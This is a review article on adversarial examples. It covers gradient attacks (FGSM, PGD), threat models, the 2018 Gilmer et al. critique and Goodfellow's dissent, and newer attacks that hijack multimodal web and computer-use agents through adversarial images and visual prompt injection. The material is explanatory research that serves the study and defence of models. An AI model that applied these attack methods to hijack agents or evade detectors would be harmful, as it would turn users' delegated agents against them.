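# Were adversarial examples ever a realistic threat? The old debate and the evidence from multimodal agents

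## What adversarial examples and multimodal agents are

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. The best-known cases are photographs with changes that are too slight for a person to notice but make an image classifier (a model that labels pictures) give the wrong label. Researchers have studied such photographs intensively since 2013 and have argued since at least 2018 about whether imperceptible changes matter much to the security of real systems. Multimodal agents have added to this debate. A multimodal agent is an AI system that reads images as well as text and acts through clicks, keystrokes or calls to other software, so misreading a picture can lead it to buy something or delete a file.

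### A broad and a narrow definition

The argument depends partly on what counts as an adversarial example. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines the term broadly, as any input that someone has deliberately built to make a model go wrong. This definition doesn't require the attacker to make only a small change, or to start from an existing input at all, so a spam email worded to get past a filter qualifies.

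The narrow definition covers only small perturbations of an input that the model handles correctly. A perturbation is a change added to an existing input, such as small shifts in an image's pixel values. Theorists still use this definition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted that much of the literature had come to use the term only in this restricted way, and argued that the defences built on it answered no specific security concern. The current US government taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), is inconsistent about whether the change must be small. Its glossary requires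 only a "modified testing sample" that makes a model misbehave, while its main text describes adversarial examples as similar to the original.

Mixing up the definitions leads people to misread evidence. If a survey of real attacks found no one using invisible changes, that would count against the importance of small perturbations but not of adversarial examples in the broad sense, since the same attackers may be fooling models with visible changes. It is safer to use "adversarial example" for the broad class and "perturbation" for attacks that change an existing input.

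### How the effect came to light

Attacks of this sort are older than their name. As Vassilev and colleagues recount, two groups showed in 2004 that senders could fool the simple linear classifiers then used in spam filters. The name came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who were studying how stable image classifiers are. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f output that label:

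minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. An exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered copy that was hard to tell from the original but that the network misclassified. AlexNet, a well-known classifier, labelled one set of pictures correctly before they were altered and labelled them all "ostrich" afterwards. Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar method in the same year.

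The result was surprising because random noise did much less damage. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, to handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set. People could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Their designed perturbations had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and brought accuracy down to zero. The damage evidently depended less on the size of a change than on its direction, meaning which pixel values went up and which went down.

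### The standard problem and how attackers search

Szegedy and colleagues fixed the error they wanted and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Later work has mostly turned this round: it fixes the largest change allowed and looks for the worst error. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker's problem is to

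maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, δ is the perturbation, and θ is the model's weights, which are set in training. The loss L measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε limits that change. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8. An attacker who wants a particular output, rather than any error, minimises the loss for that output instead.

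The budget is a proxy for human perception. Researchers assume that a small enough change does not alter what the picture shows, so any change in the model's label must be a mistake. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conceded that this set-up "does not perfectly match real-world threats", but valued it because it is precise enough to measure.

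An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. In OpenAI's example, the attacker finds which direction of change to a picture of an airplane raises the probability of "cat", then changes the picture slightly in that direction. The quickest version, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value once by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing any pixel value that exceeds the budget back within it.

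An attacker with access to the gradient does not need a lucky starting point for this search, even though a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended at different peaks, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same.

### Why so small a change is enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. In a linear model with many inputs, small changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output. This explanation was simpler than the earlier guess by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered among ordinary images.

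A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives the model 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight and lowers each input that has a negative one, both by the full 8/255. Each change adds only 0.0314 × 0.01, or about 0.0003, to the score, but all 150,528 changes together raise it by about 47.

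If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the changes are just as large, but most of them cancel out. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 388, so the score moves by only about 0.12. A person would find the same amount of change in both altered images.

Whether 47 is a lot depends on how the model uses the score. In logistic regression, a common linear classifier, a score of −10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 that the picture belongs to the class in question. Adding 0.12 leaves that probability almost where it was, while adding 47 makes it practically certain. The gap also widens with the size of the image. Doubling the height and width, with weights of the same size, raises the aligned shift to about 189 and the random one only to about 0.24. (Training on larger images may well produce smaller weights,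 so this is a tendency at most.)

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Changes that large are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A more complex network misclassified 89.4% of digits attacked with the same budget, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adding random noise to that network's training images hardly helped. Its error rate under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, as one would expect if random changes almost never line up with the weights.

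The linear explanation is disputed as an account of real networks. These networks consist of many linear regions joined together, and the explanation depends on the assumption that an image and its altered copy fall within the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that the two images lay in different regions, and that the path in the attacker's direction crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. Vassilev and colleagues mention another proposal, that models rely on features of images that do not match human perception. The arithmetic above shows how tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not settle why trained networks are so vulnerable to them.

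### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, nobody can test the claim that a system is secure, because it is unclear what the system is supposed to be secure against.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, such as labeling a picture of a cat as anything other than a cat. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose, such as "dog".

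The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights, and black-box access, where the attacker lacks them and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. In gray-box attacks, which fall in between, the attacker may know the model's design but not its weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" level for attackers who cannot even query the model. Most studies assume white-box access because it allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. That is sensible for testing, but a high success rate with white-box access is little evidence of what an outsider could do.

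An attack transfers when it was built on one model and also works on another. An attacker without the target's weights can therefore train a substitute model, use its gradients to build an attack, and try the result on the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer in their first paper by splitting the MNIST training digits into two halves and training a network on each. Perturbations built on the first network caused errors on 5.9% of digits in the second, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that fools one tends to fool the other.

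An attacker's capabilities include what they may change and how much a person would notice. Gilmer and colleagues separate several cases, two of which come up often. An indistinguishable perturbation is one that a person cannot tell from the original, even side by side. A non-suspicious input only has to look ordinary to a person who has no original for comparison. The second requirement is much looser. For example, someone who visits an unfamiliar web page has never seen the original pictures that an attacker altered.

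### Agents that act on what they read

A multimodal agent works in a loop, unlike an image classifier, which only returns a label. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li et al., 2026) divides this loop into four stages. First, the agent's software takes a screenshot of the page, often with a numbered list of its buttons and links. The model receives this with the user's request and writes a reply, perhaps that the next action is "Click [21]" because item 21 matches the product the user asked for. A parser, which is an ordinary program, then extracts the command and discards the explanation. Finally, the browser carries out the click, the page changes, and the loop starts again with a new screenshot.

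Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write such a loop as three functions:

yₜ = M(Iₜ, b, hₜ), aₜ = P(yₜ), Eₜ₊₁ = T(Eₜ, aₜ).

At step t, the model M turns the screenshot Iₜ, the user's task b and the history hₜ into an output yₜ. The parser P turns yₜ into an action aₜ, which changes the computer's state from Eₜ to Eₜ₊₁ according to the rule T. An attacker who controls part of the screenshot succeeds only if the model outputs the attacker's command, the parser accepts it, and the resulting action has the intended effect on the computer. The model may write the command in a form that the parser rejects, or the parser may accept a command that then fails because the wrong window is active.

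The most common measure in the field is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a study's criterion of success. These criteria differ between studies. Han and colleagues count the action that the browser carries out, while Liu and colleagues report separate rates for the model's text, the parsed action and the final state of the machine. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the criteria match.

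The harm an error can cause depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) distinguish browser-use agents, which work only inside web pages, from computer-use agents, which can also open files and run commands on the user's machine.

Cao and colleagues study visual prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in what an agent sees so that it follows them instead of its user. The instructions might appear in a pop-up advertisement, a chat message or an email. The attack works because generative models take in data and instructions through the same channel, so they can treat text they were only supposed to read as an order. A person looking at the screen would usually spot the injected text at once, but Cao and colleagues assume that the user has handed over the task and is not watching. Visual prompt injection is an adversarial example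 in the broad sense, but it need not involve a small perturbation.

Perturbations can also target agents, in two ways. A misperception attack makes the model misidentify what an image shows, such as mistaking one product for another in a photograph. A command attack makes the model output an instruction the attacker chose, even though that instruction isn't legible in the image.

The old sceptical case was about image classifiers and rested on five premises: real attackers do not need their changes to be invisible, a perturbation will not still work by the time it reaches the model, attackers lack the access they need to build one, simpler methods would serve them better, and a successful attack would have few consequences. Which of these premises were right about classifiers, and which still hold for agents that read screens and act with real permissions?

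## The case that imperceptible perturbations were not a real threat

The fullest statement of the sceptical case is the paper that Gilmer and colleagues published in July 2018. Four of its five authors worked at Google Brain, a Google AI research group, and one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had led the 2014 paper that proposed the linear explanation. They criticised well over fifty recent papers that proposed defences against small perturbations and justified the work as a matter of security. They accepted that the effect was real and that attackers try to fool models, but argued that the attacker in those papers did not resemble anyone a real system has to keep out.

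### The rules that defence papers assumed

Gilmer and colleagues treat security as a game between an attacker and a defender, with rules that fix what each side may do. Many of the defence papers never stated their rules, so the five authors inferred them from the way the papers ran their tests. Under these "standard rules", the defender first settles on a model. The attacker then receives a random image from the data and tries to make the model err on it within the budget ε. The usual score for a defence is

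average over (x, y) of 1[f(x + δ*) ≠ y].

As before, x is an image, y is its correct label and f is the model. δ* is the worst perturbation the attacker can find within the budget. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model errs and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of randomly drawn images on which the attacker can make the model err.

An average over random images gives no guarantee against an attacker who can choose which image to start from. The score also depends on how well the researchers search for δ*, since a weak search finds few errors and makes the defence look strong. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that were later shown to be weaker than first reported.

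The budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes many pixel values by a large amount and so exceeds the budget. Two altered copies can also be equally far from the original by a standard distance measure, even though one looks almost untouched and the other looks ruined. Raising ε does not help, because it admits more ruined pictures. Even a perfect measure of perception would not have answered the paper's main question, which was why an attacker would need to stay imperceptible at all.

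### Five kinds of attacker freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are allowed to submit. They asked anyone who studies a set of these rules for security reasons to name at least one real system that the rules fit, and they tried to do this themselves for each of five cases.

The least constrained attacker can submit any input. Their example is a thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face. The thief can hold anything up to the camera, since nobody else is watching, and hackers had already demonstrated such an attack on the iPhone X.

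A spammer has a little less freedom, because the message still has to deliver its advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues call this content-constrained input, meaning that the attacker can build the input in any way as long as it carries a particular payload. They reproduce a real spam image that its maker composed from scratch to get past a filter. There was no original picture, so there is no perturbation to measure.

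For non-suspicious input, Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement, so that a home voice assistant buys something or unlocks a security system. They admit that the example assumes the assistant does not confirm the command aloud and that someone whose suspicions matter is in the room. Without those assumptions, the attacker could play the command openly. Earlier researchers had built commands that sound like noise and commands hidden in recordings 99% similar to the original. Gilmer and colleagues wonder how much less suspicious a listener would find the near-copy than a brief burst of noise.

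With a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker starts from a particular item and may change it by any amount, as long as it stays recognisable. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that detects copies of the broadcast. The viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate cropping, a wide border or footage filmed from a television screen, and pirates did use such tricks. Someone who posts an intimate picture to harass a former partner faces the same constraint, but the people who see the picture are neutral.

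In the remaining case, which is closest to the spirit of the standard rules, the attacker must make an indistinguishable change to an input they did not choose. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would have to do this, and reported that they were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability".

The word "required" is important. They accepted that a subtle attack often has advantages, since the attacker can deny it more easily and may be able to use it for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who only prefers subtlety can make a more visible change, or start from a different picture, whenever the subtle attack fails, and a defence that blocks only small perturbations doesn't prevent this. This is a strong argument about defences but a weaker one about attacks, because it gives no reason to think that attackers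 would refuse a small perturbation that worked.

The search was also informal. Gilmer and colleagues called their examples sketches, said that they did not know all the relevant facts about the systems involved, and conceded that a realistic case might still emerge. If one did, they wanted researchers to study it empirically instead of inventing more hypothetical ones. Voting may be a candidate for a realistic case. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts reviewed physical examples and decided by majority vote which levels of noise counted as imperceptible.

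### The cases that defence papers relied on

Some defence papers briefly mentioned real-world dangers. Gilmer and colleagues examined five of these and asked whether someone with the stated goal would choose a small perturbation to achieve it.

The most common example was a stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Researchers had already fooled sign classifiers with physical alterations, but these were easy to see. An attacker who wants cars to crash at a junction has no reason to preserve the look of the sign. They can cover it with a bag or a picture of a different sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, while a subtle perturbation takes expertise and may not work on the model in the car.

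They also argued that designers have to build cars that stay safe when the sign detector is wrong, because signs blow down in the wind, go missing and turn up printed on shirts, and detectors overlook some signs that are in perfect condition. Perturbing a sign therefore seems pointless, since a misread sign should do little harm if the designers succeed, and an attacker can knock the sign over if they fail.

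That reasoning is a little hasty, because a stop sign that the car reads as a speed limit gives it false information, which may be harder to handle than a missing sign. People are also likely to fix a fallen sign sooner than one that looks normal, and Gilmer and colleagues had themselves listed late detection as one benefit of subtle attacks. Still, they were right that none of the defence papers had worked through such details for an actual car.

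Malware was a better example in one respect, because real attackers do try to evade detectors. At least two defence papers had studied it, but both assumed that the attacker could alter only a few of the features that the detector extracts from a program. Gilmer and colleagues found this implausible, because malware authors write the whole program and care only that it still runs and does its job. Sophisticated authors already produce viruses that encrypt their payload and randomise the code that decrypts it. An imperfect detector can still be worth having if its features are hard for the attacker to change, but how hard they are to change has little to do with the number altered.

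The literature's example for face recognition was a pair of patterned glasses that makes a system mistake the wearer for someone allowed to enter a building. If a guard stands at the door, the attacker must also fool the guard, so a good prosthetic disguise would work better. The guard might even have instructions to compare the visitor with the photograph the system returns. Gilmer and colleagues preferred a version in which members of a banned group try to get any one of them past the cameras. These attackers can use any disguise that still looks like an uncovered face, so the input only has to be non-suspicious.

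A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets has some reason to keep a licence plate looking normal, since the police may stop the car for something else. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone ticketed by mistake can contest it, so fooling the software would only lead to a person reading the plate. A clear spray that makes the plate overexpose in photographs, a retractable cover or fake mud would stop a person from reading it too. Cheque fraud is similar. An attacker might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank teller who compares the picture with the transaction will see the mismatch and reverse the payment, so an ordinary forgery might well go undetected for longer.

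The arguments about the guarded door, the licence plate and the cheque all rely on a person who looks at the input, or at a picture of it, and can overrule the machine. Gilmer and colleagues had good reason to expect such a person in 2018. Where nobody looks at the input, this part of the argument no longer applies, although the attacker then has even less need to be subtle.

### Attacks that need no small perturbation

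Gilmer and colleagues proposed checking, for any set of rules, whether the attacker could win without changing anything. In this "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defence in their survey made some errors on unaltered inputs and was therefore open to the attack. Many of the defences also raised this error rate as a side effect of resisting perturbations, which made the model more vulnerable to the test set attack than it would have been with no defence.

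People were already doing something like this for fun. "Not Hotdog" was a popular phone app for detecting hot dogs in photographs, and Gilmer and colleagues collected examples that users had posted on Twitter after fooling it. Some users had staged a scene, such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume, but others had just photographed a granola bar or a traffic cone. They had no access to the model and presumably no special knowledge of machine learning. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog review of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, drew the practical lesson that a company should worry first about crowds of internet trolls who try anything that occurs to them, and only later about a sophisticated opponent.

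Ordinary errors and adversarial ones may also have a common cause. For one artificial dataset, Gilmer and other co-authors had proved that a model with any ordinary errors must have errors close to most of its inputs. An attacker could reliably find these nearby errors even when the model's ordinary error rate was below one in a hundred million. There was no such proof for photographs, but *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer et al., 2019) later gave experimental and theoretical evidence that errors under small perturbations and errors on randomly noisy images are two forms of the same phenomenon.

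A blog commentary on Gilmer and colleagues supported their main point but objected that, if an adversarial example is any input that a system gets wrong, it becomes hard to tell a secure model from an accurate one. The objection has some force against the test set attack, in which the attacker only selects existing inputs.

This objection has less force against the paper's one experiment, in which the attacker does alter the input. Mądry and colleagues had built a defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken within the standard rules, despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues kept the digits legible but dropped the limit on the size of the change. They altered only the background, away from the pen strokes and their immediate surroundings, and the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. No sensible limit would allow changes this large, because it would also allow pictures of other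 digits. Better defences of the same type were therefore unlikely to help.

They also drew a single line across each digit at a random angle. This attack did not use the model's weights, design or training data, and it took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

The digit task stood in for a filter that tries to block intimate pictures of a particular person. An attacker trying to evade that filter must keep the person recognisable but can change the background in any way. It is debatable how well the result carries over to real filters, because handwritten digits have unusually plain backgrounds and the defence had never claimed to resist large changes. But the result shows that a model can withstand small perturbations well and still have no resistance to an attacker with a more realistic constraint.

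### Goodfellow's dissent

The paper concludes from these attacks that a model that makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs should generally be easier to attack, so anything that raises the ordinary error rate should count as making the system less secure. Goodfellow disagreed, and a subsection of the paper gives his view that the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant to security. He thought it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it, and use it against other models.

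His example was the fast gradient sign method, which produces one altered copy of an image for a given perturbation budget. That copy is a single point with no volume in the space of possible images, so a random search would never find it. But an attacker who knows the method can compute it directly, and on most undefended models it is very likely to cause an error.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out what repetition alone can do. Suppose a model has an ordinary error rate r and the attacker may submit m inputs. The attacker tries ordinary images until one fails, which takes 1/r attempts on average, and then submits that same image every time. The error rate under attack is about

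(m − 1/r) / m.

With an ordinary error rate of r = 2% and m = 10,000 attempts, the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find a mistake and can then repeat it 9,950 times. Counting the first mistake, the model is wrong 99.51% of the time. Keeping that figure down to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000, and even then a longer attack would push the figure up. Goodfellow concluded that reducing ordinary errors, as his co-authors advised, would not stop an attacker who can repeat one. Making the model answer partly at random does not solve the problem either, since the attacker can look for an input that it gets wrong more than half the time. He suggested models that keep changing after release as a direction for research, not as a working defence.

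The benefit of being able to repeat an error depends on how difficult or risky it is to find the first one. Goodfellow gave the example of someone trying on different pairs of patterned glasses at a guarded entrance, who risks arrest with each attempt, so a low error rate is a real deterrent. He contrasted this with someone trying to get a fake political video past a detector, who can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and widely share whichever one passes. The attacker with the glasses is in a similar position if they can buy a copy of the face recognition system and test the glasses at home, or build a similar model on which attacks transfer.

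Goodfellow also disputed the claim that any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs makes a system less secure, because the right trade-off depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by c percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by g points on attacked ones, and a share p of all inputs comes from attackers. The defence improves overall accuracy if p × g is greater than (1 − p) × c, or p is greater than c / (c + g). For one defence on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the break-even share was about 7.1%. Most systems are attacked less often than that, so the calculation does not obviously favour the defence. The true threshold may be higher, because a stronger attack could reduce g.

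Goodfellow also doubted that the standard rules described a current threat. A month before the joint paper, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), which summarised his lecture to security researchers, called the small-perturbation problem a toy game and "not a current, applied security problem", though he valued it as basic research. In the same lecture he said that, of two models with the same volume of errors, he would prefer the one whose mistakes are harder to find, less useful to the attacker and less likely to transfer. The five authors therefore agreed that nobody had shown that attackers need invisible perturbations. They disagreed about whether the rarity of an error offers any protection, and Goodfellow's arithmetic on this is hard to answer.

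### Where the five premises came from

The wider sceptical case has five premises, and only some come from this paper. Two clearly do: that no attacker needs the perturbation to be invisible, and that simpler attacks exist. The paper supports both with examples and reasoning. It does not survey what real attackers do, beyond pointing to spam, malware, pirated video and the hot dog app.

The premise that the consequences are limited comes partly from their remarks that cars must cope with missing signs, that people review traffic photographs and that banks reverse bad payments. Others had made the same point about cars. According to Autoblog (2017), Tarek El-Gaaly, a researcher at the self-driving company Voyage, argued that a car could use context, such as its location, to notice that it had misread a sign. In 2019, after researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used road markings to steer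 a Tesla towards the opposing lane, Tesla called this "not a real-world concern" because the driver can take over at any time, the South China Morning Post reported. That reply assumes that the driver is paying attention, and the argument about cheques makes the same assumption about the teller.

Other critics argued that perturbations do not survive being scanned or photographed. Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, started with 10,000 altered digits that all fooled a classifier. To imitate scanning, they shifted each image slightly, added noise, blurred it and cropped it. The classifier then read 79.68% of the digits correctly. When they instead turned every pixel fully black or fully white, a routine step in reading documents, it read 99.24% correctly. They concluded that for text, adversarial examples were "an academic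 curiosity, not a security threat". Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued much the same about printed stop signs seen from a moving car, although three of the four researchers soon made physical objects that did fool detectors.

The digits were an easy test for the sceptics, because the fast gradient sign perturbations were only just large enough to fool the classifier and nobody had designed them to survive scanning. Graese and colleagues did not extend their claim to attackers who submit an image digitally, such as someone trying to get a picture past an online filter, because no scanner or camera comes between the attacker and the model. Gilmer and colleagues noted that a subtly altered stop sign may fail to fool a real car, but their case would stand even if every perturbation reached the model intact.

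The remaining premise, that attackers lack access to the model, was common at the time. Modern Descartes' reviewer had at first assumed that the famous altered photographs were of no practical use, partly because making them required access to the network's inner workings. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) noted in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that most methods needed either the model's gradients or its confidence scores, which real systems rarely reveal. The usual alternative, training a substitute model, was cumbersome and required suitable training data. To solve this problem, they introduced a method that needs only the model's final answer.

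Gilmer and colleagues did not rely on this premise either. They did warn against assuming that the attacker knows too much, since a social media site might ban an attacker after the first forbidden upload. But their random lines and the hot dog photographs fooled models whose inner workings the attacker never used. So a lack of access protects a system at most against small, carefully computed perturbations, and does little to stop an attacker who is willing to make a visible change and can keep trying after a few failures.

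## Why researchers kept studying small perturbations

Research on adversarial examples kept growing after the critics had made their case. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher and the first author of the 2019 guide to testing defences, kept a running list of papers. Carlini's reading guide (2018), last updated in November 2019, put the total at more than 1,000. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list and counted another 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, about eight a day.

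These totals cover more than small perturbations. The Waseda group rates papers with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries and keeps any that score at least 40%. Its list therefore includes work on poisoned training data and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a language model's safety training.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) mentions a "growing acknowledgement" that the small-perturbation setting was contrived and not a realistic security concern. But the setting was convenient to work in, and some researchers studied it for reasons unrelated to attackers.

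### What the pixel budget makes easy

When researchers keep pixel changes within a small limit, the altered image has the same correct label as the original, so nobody has to relabel it. A program can then attack thousands of images and score the model's answers automatically.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) shows how much work a pixel budget saves. Two months after the critique by Gilmer and colleagues, it proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image. The model had to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or decline to answer. It also had to get at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures right, so that it couldn't win by always declining. A submitted image had no original to take its label from, so people had to judge every one. An attack counted only if all the judges agreed on what the picture showed and the model confidently gave the other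 answer. Because of the judging, the organisers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day. A test within a pixel budget needs no judges and can cover all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

The search for attacks is just as easy to automate. Carlini explained why in a talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024). An attack follows the gradient of the loss, as training does, so anyone who can train a model can also attack it. Ordinary software has no comparable method, so people have to look for most bugs one at a time. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a new defence for image classifiers worked.

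Because small perturbations leave the correct label unchanged and attacks can be automated, any two groups can compete on a single score, accuracy under attack with a fixed limit on perturbation size. Goodfellow traces this measure to the 2014 paper that proposed the linear explanation. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defends it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. An unrestricted attacker can also make tiny changes, so a model that fails this test is not secure against that attacker. Larger changes may still defeat a model that passes, as they did the defended digit classifier.

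Researchers could also see from the score when progress stopped. In a 2024 talk, Carlini showed a chart of the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Progress looked roughly linear up to 2020, then levelled off. If the earlier trend had continued, accuracy would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk.

### How a puzzle became a security problem

The first papers on imperceptible perturbations, from 2013 and 2014, were more about generalization than attackers. Generalization is how well a model handles inputs it was not trained on. In a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini described these papers as "entirely focused on generalization". A parallel line of research had considered security since at least 2004, when it studied attacks on spam filters. Gilmer and colleagues found that by 2018, defence papers routinely cited security as the reason for working on small perturbations.

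In a March 2019 forum post, *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, Catherine Olsson, one of the researchers behind the bird-or-bicycle contest, tried to separate the two. She wrote that machine learning experts usually know the difference, while journalists and policy people often miss it. She drew on alignment researcher Abram Demski's distinction between work on an intellectual puzzle and work toward some further end. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a cat can be a good puzzle even if no attacker would make one.

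One commenter under the post suggested that researchers may think of small perturbations as a research problem but present them as a practical one because they believe reviewers expect it. This is a guess, but it fits the defence papers that mention stop signs and never examine a car. Another commenter compared the work to theory that relies on assumptions known to be false, in the hope that the resulting clarity will later help with a real problem. If that is the justification, someone eventually has to drop the false assumptions and check whether the results still hold.

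### Reasons that need no attacker

Carlini and colleagues gave one such reason in their guide to testing defences. Even when a model is more accurate than people on ordinary images, an attacker can often reduce it to random guessing, which is far worse than even the least informed person would do. Robustness therefore measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy does not. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap between models and people, since people who see an image only briefly also misclassify some adversarial examples.

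Researchers also studied small perturbations because models can fail by accident. Brown and colleagues wanted models that never make confident mistakes, whether or not anyone is trying to cause them. They gave the example of a home assistant that mishears who should receive a sensitive message. It can ask if it recognises that it is unsure, but will send the message to the wrong person if it is wrongly confident. Carlini similarly argued in 2024 that making a classifier label a cat as guacamole is no real threat, but that if a determined attacker can't make a model fail in some way, it won't fail that way by chance either.

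That argument holds in only one direction, because an attacker's success is weak evidence of how often the same failure would happen by accident. On handwritten digits, for example, random noise had already proved much less effective than deliberate perturbations at causing errors.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave the most influential scientific reason. It argued that many perturbations work because they alter patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right label.

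They define a feature f as any number computed from an image x, and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

which means that it tends to point towards the correct label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation δ:

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Suppose the first average is 0.3, and an attacker can lower y · f(x) by 0.5 on every image. The average under attack is then −0.2. The feature helps predict the label on ordinary images but tends to point to the wrong label on attacked ones, which makes it useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using such a feature as much as any other, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts the labels.

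To show that real photographs contain these features, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image in CIFAR-10, chose a target class and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier give that class. They then relabelled the image as that class, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. When they picked the target classes at random, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing.

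In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. A classifier that relied only on what people can see would have learned to give the wrong answer for every class. The new classifier still got 43.7% of the unaltered photographs right, and 64.4% in the same experiment on a subset of ImageNet, so the perturbations must have carried information that also helps classify ordinary photographs.

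This would also explain transfer, since models trained on similar data tend to pick up the same invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by perturbations built on the original model.

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each reproduced the relabelling result, according to the overview *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a partial alternative explanation for the version with random labels, which is that the perturbations can also leak faint traces of robust features. This leakage accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points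 of the 88% accuracy. He found no sign of it in the harder version.

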